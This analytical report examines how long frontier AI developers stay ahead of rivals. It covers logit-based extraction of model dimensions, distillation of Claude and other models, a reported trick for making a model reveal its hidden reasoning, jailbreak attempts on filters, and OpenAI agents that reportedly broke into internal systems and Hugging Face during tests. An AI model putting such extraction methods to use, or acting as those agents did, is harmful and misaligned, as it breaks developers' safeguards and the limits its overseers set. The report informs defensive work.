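Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is calculated. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose lag had grown from 64 to 93 days because 29 days had passed since its release. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at both four months and 8 points, but at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right because scores jump when developers release new models. An open-weight model may match a score that the leaders reached four months ago and still be far below their newest model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and measure the time between them.

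The gap also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, in July, Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites. But in British and American government tests of its hacking skills, it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

A developer can lose its lead on benchmarks well before it loses its customers, because customers care about other things. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no single set can measure the gap between open and closed models over several years. It also claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, since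 the model has millions of downloads, but it helps explain why OpenAI's business survived R1 so easily.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese developers could now fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls on chips, immature Chinese alternatives and a crackdown on distillation.

All these estimates count from the day the leading model became public, so they understate the true lead. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival matches it three months after the release, the developer was nine months ahead.

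### If OpenAI had kept o1 secret

OpenAI had probably been ahead for longer than 130 days. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. If Q* was an early stage of o1, as many people assumed, OpenAI had the beginnings of the method for ten months before it released o1, and no rival released anything similar in that time. Within about four months of o1's release, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot AI had all shown reasoning models.

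Rivals were already searching in the same area, so the release may have mattered less than this suggests. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with AlphaGo-style learning as a "holy grail" for many leading AI laboratories. Base models were also getting better. Guo and colleagues argue that a good base model already has the potential to reason, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. By late 2024 several developers had all of these. If o1 had stayed secret, one of them would probably still have found the method, perhaps six months to a year later than rivals actually did.

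The current gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show how much secrecy would help a leading developer now. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese developers' abilities into those that are homegrown and those that come from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. This division is also useful to a developer considering withholding its models, because withholding would cut off distillation but wouldn't stop a rival's own researchers from making advances.

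The number of rivals matters at least as much as their skill. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers but dozens of strong Chinese ones. A single rival with a 5 percent chance each month of finding a secret method will take 20 months on average. If ten such rivals search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 40 percent, and the average wait falls to two and a half months. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire the same people, so their searches are not fully independent, and the wait would be somewhat longer.

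DeepSeek published its method, so developers that had not found it themselves could read how it was done. If a successful rival kept the method secret instead, the original developer would still be ahead of everyone else.

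## Claude and GPT behind an interface: what a model's outputs give away

OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning so that rivals could not train on it. But it still had to send customers answers, as every developer with an API does, and a rival can sign up as a customer. The rival can then use the answers to work out facts about the model, such as its size, or to train its own model (distillation).

Researchers showed in 2024 that measuring a model from outside was cheap but revealed very little. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, extracts much more, and by 2026 American developers were accusing Chinese ones of collecting tens of millions of answers. Distillation probably shortens a lead by one to three months, though the public evidence is poor.

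### Measuring a model from outside

A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector. From this it calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The scores come from multiplying the hidden vector by a fixed table of weights, W, which is the model's last layer:

scores = W × hidden vector

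The hidden vector might have 4,000 numbers and the list of scores 100,000. Because those 4,000 numbers determine all the scores, the scores can't vary freely, and their pattern reveals how many numbers the vector has. Two teams exploited this independently in March 2024: Carlini, Paleka and colleagues in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

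Suppose a toy model has a four-word vocabulary and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b. It scores "cat" as a, "dog" as b, "fish" as a + b and "bird" as a − b.

| Request | Hidden vector (secret) | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A customer who sees only the scores can notice that the last row is twice the first plus the second. However many requests the customer sends, every new row will be a mixture of the first two. Rows of four unrelated numbers would almost never behave like this, so the hidden vector must have two numbers. In linear algebra, the rank is the largest number of rows you can choose so that none is a mixture of the others, and here it can't be higher than the length of the hidden vector.

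With a real model, the customer collects thousands of rows until the rank stops rising. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the rank stopped at 2,048, the correct value.

Commercial APIs did not show the complete list of token scores. OpenAI's gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues could recover the whole list by promoting different tokens in each request. They tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

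| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five lengths and asked the team not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5. But Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,096, which they had obtained for less than $1,000.

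None of this came close to stealing a model. LLaMA 65B, another open model in the tests, has a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its last layer holds 262 million weights, or 0.4 percent of the total. Even that layer comes out scrambled by an unknown transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers underneath, whose calculations are more complicated than a single multiplication. The length of the hidden vector roughly indicates a model's size, and so what it costs to run. A competitor might find that useful but would still have to build the model itself.

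OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. One option was to stop customers from adjusting scores and viewing probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Such changes hurt some honest customers, who used the adjustments to control what the model wrote. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that outsiders can use the scores to check which model a company is serving, or whether it has changed the model without announcing it.

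### How distillation works

Developers distill their own models as ordinary engineering, usually to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading American developers, contrasts this with distillation by outsiders. A developer can train the smaller model, or student, on the probabilities and internal numbers of the larger one, the teacher, while an outsider often has only the teacher's text.

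The outsider proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Write many questions about the skill it wants to copy.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Throw away bad answers, for example by running code to see whether it works.
4. Train the student until it is more likely to give the answers that remain.

The last step depends on what the outsider can see. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from what its trainers want. If the teacher's probabilities are visible, the loss for each token is:

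loss = −Σ p(v) × log q(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v, q(v) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If only text is visible, the outsider has to fall back on plain fine-tuning, which uses just the token w that the teacher actually wrote:

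loss = −log q(w)

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 70 percent to "cat" as the next word, 25 percent to "dog" and 5 percent to "fish", while the student assigns 50, 25 and 25. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, its loss is 0.90, which would fall to 0.75 if it matched the teacher. This single example is enough to show that the student should raise its probability for "cat", keep "dog" the same and lower "fish".

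With text alone, the student will probably be trained only on "cat". The loss is 0.69, and training reduces it by steadily raising the probability the student gives to "cat", even though the teacher gave some probability to other words. The outsider would need dozens of answers to the same question to learn that "fish" was possible but unlikely. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient, but a rival can partly make up for this by buying more text.

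A rival can also use the teacher without imitating its answers. Reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used for R1, requires problems and a way to score the model's attempts. The teacher can write the problems or score the attempts. A student trained this way might surpass the teacher, because it learns from its own attempts instead of copying the teacher's solutions.

### Which abilities transfer

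Training on a model's outputs transfers mathematical reasoning well. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two ways of improving an open model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, while fine-tuning on R1's written solutions brought it to 73 percent with far less computation.

Training a model on another model's outputs can take very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a similar open model on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its score on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME rose from 8 to 15, or to 17 when the researchers forced it to think for longer, which put it ahead of o1-preview. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

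A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the open model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed and learned from Gemini's outputs how to use it. This limits how much distillation can help a rival without a strong model of its own. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer often learned less from a strong model's long reasoning than from shorter, simpler solutions.

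Training on another model's outputs transfers factual knowledge badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated these models about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the models had picked up its style and hardly any of its knowledge, except on topics that the training examples covered well. A student model can learn to reason from examples, but it can't work out an obscure date from other dates.

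Agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete a long task, probably falls in between. The customer sees every command the model issues, even if its reasoning stays hidden, so there is a lot to copy. But a record of a strong model doing things right doesn't show a weaker one how to recover from its own mistakes. Learning that takes practice, which requires chips and realistic tasks.

A rival that trains on a model's outputs also can't easily copy what that model refuses to do. Refusals by American models may be one reason Kimi K3 did badly in the government hacking tests, though there could well be others.

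The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that distillers most want a model's reasoning, because it is among the most expensive abilities to develop. American developers have described distillation campaigns that fit this pattern.

### The campaigns

| When disclosed | Accused | Model targeted | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Claude | over 150,000 exchanges |
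| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Claude | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Claude | over 13 million exchanges |
| February 2026 | unnamed | Gemini | over 100,000 prompts |
| June 2026 | people linked to Alibaba | Claude | 28.8 million exchanges |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Claude | over 23 million exchanges |
| September 2026 | partly people working for Moonshot AI | OpenAI's models | 15,000 suspicious users |

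Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the fullest description. It accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The companies gained access through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, the service opened another.

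DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest and perhaps the cleverest. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria for use in reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to them, which produces training material even if Claude's real reasoning was different. Moonshot targeted tool use, coding and computer use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

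Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. This is the best illustration so far of how quickly rivals can start copying a model after its release.

The campaigns collected enough data to be useful. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges were more than four times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to refine R1, and far fewer can be enough. The data was also cheap. If answers in the Alibaba-linked campaign averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost under $900,000.

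But no company could build a frontier model from these answers alone. On the same assumption, 28.8 million answers come to about 58 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train the base model for R1.

In June, Anthropic told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to extract responses from Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, it tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). That total may include the 3.4 million exchanges from February.

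Google and OpenAI made similar complaints. Google told NBC News that a single campaign had sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, and it blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge (The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*). OpenAI accused DeepSeek, in a memo to Congress, of trying to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). In passages of the memo quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had disguised where their requests came from.

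OpenAI's disclosure on 30 September was its most worrying because it concerned the model's hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI first noticed a few suspicious requests on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, and by the time it shut the operation down on 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users. They had found a way to make the model repeat its protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases. OpenAI fixed the flaw but said that other companies' models had it too.

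Outside researchers had found a similar weakness that summer and suggested in a paper that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, might have used it (The Stack's *Stolen valor*). For two years developers had treated hidden reasoning as the safest part of a commercial model. If rivals could read it, they had the material OpenAI had been protecting since o1.

### Washington's response

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, took up the developers' complaints in an April 2026 memo. He promised that the government would share information with the companies and help them coordinate their defences. Lawfare, which covers national security law, agreed with his account of the problem but found the proposed actions underwhelming. A State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

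In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation that named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies traced the activity back to late 2024 and listed the models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage CyberScoop quoted.

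eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies' software automatically switched to another route when a provider cut one off, and that the companies checked whether providers had altered a model's answers to spoil them for training. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations in the advisory.

### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude

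The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Within days, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and used its outputs in K3 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers elsewhere had seen no evidence for the claim, and that some credited K3's performance to Moonshot's own technical innovations. OpenAI's September disclosure doesn't settle the matter, because it included no technical evidence for blaming people working for Moonshot, and most of the activity it described took place after K3 was released.

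Access to chips is another explanation. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were decisive for K3's development. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that regards distillation as a serious threat, also describes chip smuggling and renting computers abroad as ways around American export controls. Distillation and access to chips are compatible explanations, since a company needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

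The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic supports export controls, and argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive if people knew how much of it came from American models. OpenAI and Google would like to discourage customers from switching to cheaper competitors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted an analyst who said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

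Still, Moonshot very likely did some distilling. Anthropic says that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In November a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed its work, which they could hardly have done if Moonshot wasn't distilling.

The evidence is weakest on what the collected answers were for. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how many were used to train a finished model, or how much worse the model would have been without them. Engineers at Chinese companies might also have used Claude just to write software. Anthropic says the requests looked quite different from normal use, with thousands of variations on the same narrow task, but it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check.

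The official claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' strategy goes well beyond the public evidence. DeepSeek has denied copying other models' outputs for R1, and its published method works without them. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times larger. This work shows that the companies do more than copy other models' answers.

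### Defences and what they cost

AI developers can hide a model's reasoning and show a summary instead. This keeps the best training material from imitators, unless someone finds a way around it, but it also prevents customers from seeing why an answer went wrong. In May 2025, Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries, hiding the kind of output that Muennighoff and colleagues had used a few months earlier. Software developers complained that they could no longer find the mistakes in their own instructions.

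Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for government identification before they could use some of its models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that distillers exploited most. Anthropic also wants customers from these groups, and some will go to a competitor with fewer checks.

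Excluding a whole group of customers costs more. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. An executive told the Financial Times that the company would lose revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which was probably a few percent of its sales at the time. Distillers still got access by other means, as the campaigns of 2026 show.

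To detect distillers, developers look for suspicious patterns across many accounts, such as identical timing, shared payment methods and repetitive requests. This causes customers no trouble when it works, but even an excellent detector will make mistakes at this scale. If Anthropic's detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand of its 40 million customers, that would be 40,000 customers, more than the number of accounts in the Alibaba-linked campaign. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce these mistakes but let more distillers through. To spot coordinated accounts, a developer must also keep and compare records of what its customers ask, which some will dislike.

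A developer could also alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training other models. Anthropic says it is working on this. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Antidistillation Sampling* that changing how a model's words are sampled can harm student models trained on its answers, though it also makes the original model somewhat less accurate. This is the riskiest defence commercially, because customers pay for the best answer the model can give. If they suspected a company of degrading answers on purpose, they might trust it less even when it wasn't doing so.

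Contract terms cost developers almost nothing. American developers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, which probably restrains American companies that have something to lose in court. The ban does little against a company in China that signed up under a false name. The developer can close the account, but it would have trouble winning damages, and American copyright law generally doesn't protect text that a machine wrote.

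The remaining option is to limit who gets the model at all, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Rivals can get around all these defences by distilling another company's models instead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had slowed Chinese developers. But Constantin, citing the same reporting, says Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were good enough to be attractive substitutes. However much Anthropic spends on protecting Claude, Moonshot can still learn from the best model that another company protects poorly.

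The defences still help a leader if Moonshot has to learn from a substitute that is, say, three months behind Claude. But when other developers don't defend their models, a developer with a narrow lead gains very little by defending its own, while one far ahead of everybody gains a lot.

### How many months distillation saves

Nobody has trained the same frontier model with and without a rival's outputs and published the difference, so any estimate of how much those outputs help is a guess from indirect evidence.

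Distillation can't remove the whole lead, because copying takes time. A rival has to wait for the release, collect answers, train on them and test the result. The Alibaba-linked campaign spent 45 days collecting answers. If training and testing take another month, a model built on those answers will appear about two and a half months after the release. A rival can be faster only if it already has most of the ability or needs far fewer answers.

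The delays of late 2026 suggest that losing access hurts, but not enormously. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One of Reuters' sources blamed better safeguards for part of the delay, which would put their effect at a month or so. The longer delays that people expect are mostly due to restrictions on chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence before foreign data centres can give Chinese companies large amounts of American computing power. If Moonshot lost all its overseas capacity, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027.

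Ahmed's forecast that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind gives a rough upper limit on the effect of distillation. Epoch AI's average gaps are seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight ones, so the obstacles in the forecast would add two to five months. Distillation can account for only part of that increase, because the forecast also reflects chip shortages.

Losing access to Claude's outputs would probably delay a capable rival with its own base model and enough chips by one to three months. The delay might be close to zero for a company like DeepSeek, which was the smallest user of Claude in Anthropic's account and had a good method of its own. A company that depended on Claude's answers for most of its coding data might lose six months. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that abilities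 built through distillation may not last as defences improve. If so, the companies that have distilled most have the most to lose, and individual delays will differ widely from the average.

Three months would be most of a four-month lead. But $17 billion a quarter would be far too much for Anthropic to give up for one to three months of extra lead if preventing distillation were the only benefit. Withholding only the newest model costs less and still works reasonably well against distillation, because rivals can then copy only the older models on sale.

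## Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected customers only

Anthropic announced its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but let only about fifty chosen organisations use it, because it judged the model too good at finding software flaws for a public release. It continued to sell its older models. Nine weeks later it began selling a model of the same class to everyone, with filters that block requests for help with hacking.

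Restricting the release of Claude Mythos Preview probably cost Anthropic little, because it didn't have enough chips to serve the model widely. The restriction also kept others from training their own models on its answers for nine weeks. But rivals still learned a good deal about what the model could do, because Anthropic published about 245 pages on it the day it was released.

### Who got access and what they paid

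Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the programme of the same name, which gave partners access to the model. Eleven organisations joined at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as scanning their own code for flaws, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could.

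Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in usage credits. After using the credits, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model. Reading 10 million tokens of code and writing 1 million tokens about it would cost $375 with Mythos Preview and $75 with Opus 4.6.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

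Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before any announcement and some time before selected customers received it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. Staff then used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to a risk report by Anthropic.

### How dangerous it was

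Anthropic said it restricted the release because the model was dangerous, and it had good evidence. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

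Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasted this limited release with the case of GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld without knowing what people might do with it. Under a general release, anyone with a credit card could have used Mythos Preview to attack nearly all the software on Earth. American officials seem to have agreed that the threat was real, since the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the country's biggest banks to discuss it.

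*Anthropic limits release of its Mythos model to large enterprises* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reported that Aisle, a security startup, claimed to have replicated much of Mythos's work within days. If so, attackers could have done some of the same damage without Mythos. But a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where it is, so Aisle's claim does not show that other models would have found the same flaws unprompted.

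As Anthropic noted in the system card, its safety policy did not require the restriction, so the decision rested on the company's own judgement. The timing of its later statements about safeguards is a little odd. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it announced that it had them. The safeguards were presumably in their last tests that week, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already told customers on 28 May to expect Mythos-class models "in the coming weeks", so it seems to have been working towards a date.

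### Too few chips to serve it

A shortage of inference capacity would explain some of that timing. Anthropic described Mythos as "very expensive" to serve in a draft blog post that it accidentally made public before the launch, and planned to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. Anthropic's sales had more than doubled in the first two months of the year, and Claude was becoming less reliable because the servers couldn't keep up. Anthropic had also begun to limit how much customers could use Claude during peak hours.

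Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's fears of misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve the model at scale. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him three days after the announcement.

In the Bloomberg interview *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei denied that Anthropic had bought too little compute by any reasonable standard. It had planned for compute to grow tenfold in a year, but then revenue more than tripled in a single quarter. Amodei said a company that could use more compute would get it, but "it might just take a month or two", which is about how long the public had to wait for a Mythos-class model.

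The price is also consistent with this explanation. In June Anthropic charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for a model it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Either the company had made the model much cheaper to run, as the leaked draft said it would have to, or the April price had included a large margin to keep demand down.

Since June, the restricted Mythos and the public Fable have been the same model at the same price, so danger can explain why Anthropic still restricts Mythos, but a shortage of chips cannot. The shortage is probably a large part of why Anthropic did not sell the public even a filtered version for the first nine weeks. Even if Mythos Preview had been harmless, most customers would probably have had to wait.

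### Protection from copying, and publicity

*Release tension* (2026), an article in The Economist, suggested that restricting a model also makes it harder to steal. Anthropic did not give this as a reason in April, but the benefit was real. The distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June, entirely within the nine weeks of restricted release, so the distillers presumably got answers only from Anthropic's older models.

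Preventing distillation was probably not the main motive, because Anthropic gave up most of that protection when it began public sales. It did build a distillation detector into the public model. Anthropic passes suspicious requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them, and informs the user. This is considerate towards honest customers, but the notice also lets distillers identify which answers to discard. If Kratsios's disputed claim about Kimi K3 is true, Moonshot needed only a few weeks of public access to Fable 5 to distill it.

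Exclusivity helped commercially because it was excellent publicity. The board of one Asian bank called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access to Mythos. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that the programme would appeal to companies' security chiefs, who are valuable customers.

*Release tension* described another advantage of withholding a model. Coding tools such as Cursor let customers switch easily between developers' models, but they can't offer a model they have no access to, so some customers may choose the developer's own tools instead. Anthropic gained little from this in the spring, since most users of its own coding tool couldn't get Mythos Preview either. It has since moved its code-scanning product, Claude Security, from the public models it used in June to Mythos 5.2, which competitors can't freely buy.

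Amodei said in the Bloomberg interview that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. The claim is plausible, although a chief executive has an obvious reason to describe a safety decision as a sacrifice. A company mainly interested in money would have released a filtered version as soon as it had the chips. Anthropic roughly did that, so its commercial motive is hard to separate from the others.

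### One model, sold in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its approved partners on 9 June. It has since updated them twice.

| Launched in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Price per million tokens, input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | none | Mythos Preview | $25 and $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10 and $50 |
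| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 |

The two versions have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Separate AI systems called classifiers check what Fable's users ask. When they detect a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an Opus model answers instead. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, though some of the blocked requests would be harmless. Most customers therefore lose very little. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 75.3 percent.

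The public version is only as safe as its filters, because the dangerous abilities are still in the weights. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the filters whatever the request) without finding one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* judged that the cautious April release was justified, but reported that somebody had apparently got past Fable's filters soon after its launch.

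Within days of that launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its statement, reproduced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). Its other models stayed on sale. Fable returned at the start of July, and Anthropic restored Mythos to some American organisations once the government approved. A developer may therefore have to withhold a frontier model even after choosing to sell it.

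Anthropic has gradually let more people apply for Mythos. In October it replaced the partnership with three levels of access for security professionals, and biologists can apply through a separate scheme. By December Mythos was a product for specialists, who had to apply for access.

Anthropic also tried to keep one commercially sensitive ability away from rivals. It made Fable 5 give weaker answers to people building frontier AI, at first without telling them. After a backlash, it began disclosing when this happened but kept the restriction. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* compared this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, and argued that the safety justification was hollow. Whatever Anthropic's motive, this kind of filter would appeal to a developer that wants to protect its lead, because the developer could sell the model to banks and hospitals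 while making it less useful to rival laboratories. But it is hard to tell those laboratories apart from ordinary customers who do machine learning, and those customers will resent getting worse answers for the same money.

### OpenAI's restricted models and the Astra delay

On 14 April, a week after Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-5.4 with stronger hacking skills, available only to vetted users. The ordinary GPT-5.4 was already on public sale, so OpenAI was withholding only a specialised version of its newest model from the general public.

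OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners before the public, at the government's request, according to *The Price of Entry to the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026). In Tunguz's view, developers and governments are dividing the market into those who may use the best models and those who may not. Customers can also be excluded for reasons other than danger. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor's API access in November, citing earlier breaches of contract by Elon Musk's companies.

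In August OpenAI paused parts of its work on its next model, Astra, but promised to release it eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI's agents had broken into internal systems during tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers at OpenAI were worried because the problem was more widespread than they first thought.

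Pausing work on a model can shrink a developer's lead more than withholding the model from customers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to write code and generate data from February, while customers waited. A developer that stops work loses some of that benefit while its rivals carry on. OpenAI's pause covered only part of the work, and GPT-6 Astra was out by the autumn, so OpenAI probably lost little of its lead.

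### What the restriction cost

Anthropic has not published its revenue from Mythos, so the cost of restricting it can only be estimated roughly. The $100 million in credits comes to about $2 million for each of the first fifty organisations. If each of them used that much in a quarter, and each of the 150 that joined in June did the same, the 200 organisations would bring in $400 million a quarter at the April price, or about 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. At the June price, the same usage would bring in only $160 million.

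A public release can earn far more than a release to selected customers. Fable was on sale throughout the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $17 billion. If Fable accounted for a fifth of that, it earned $3.4 billion, about twenty times as much as the 200 partners would have paid at the same price.

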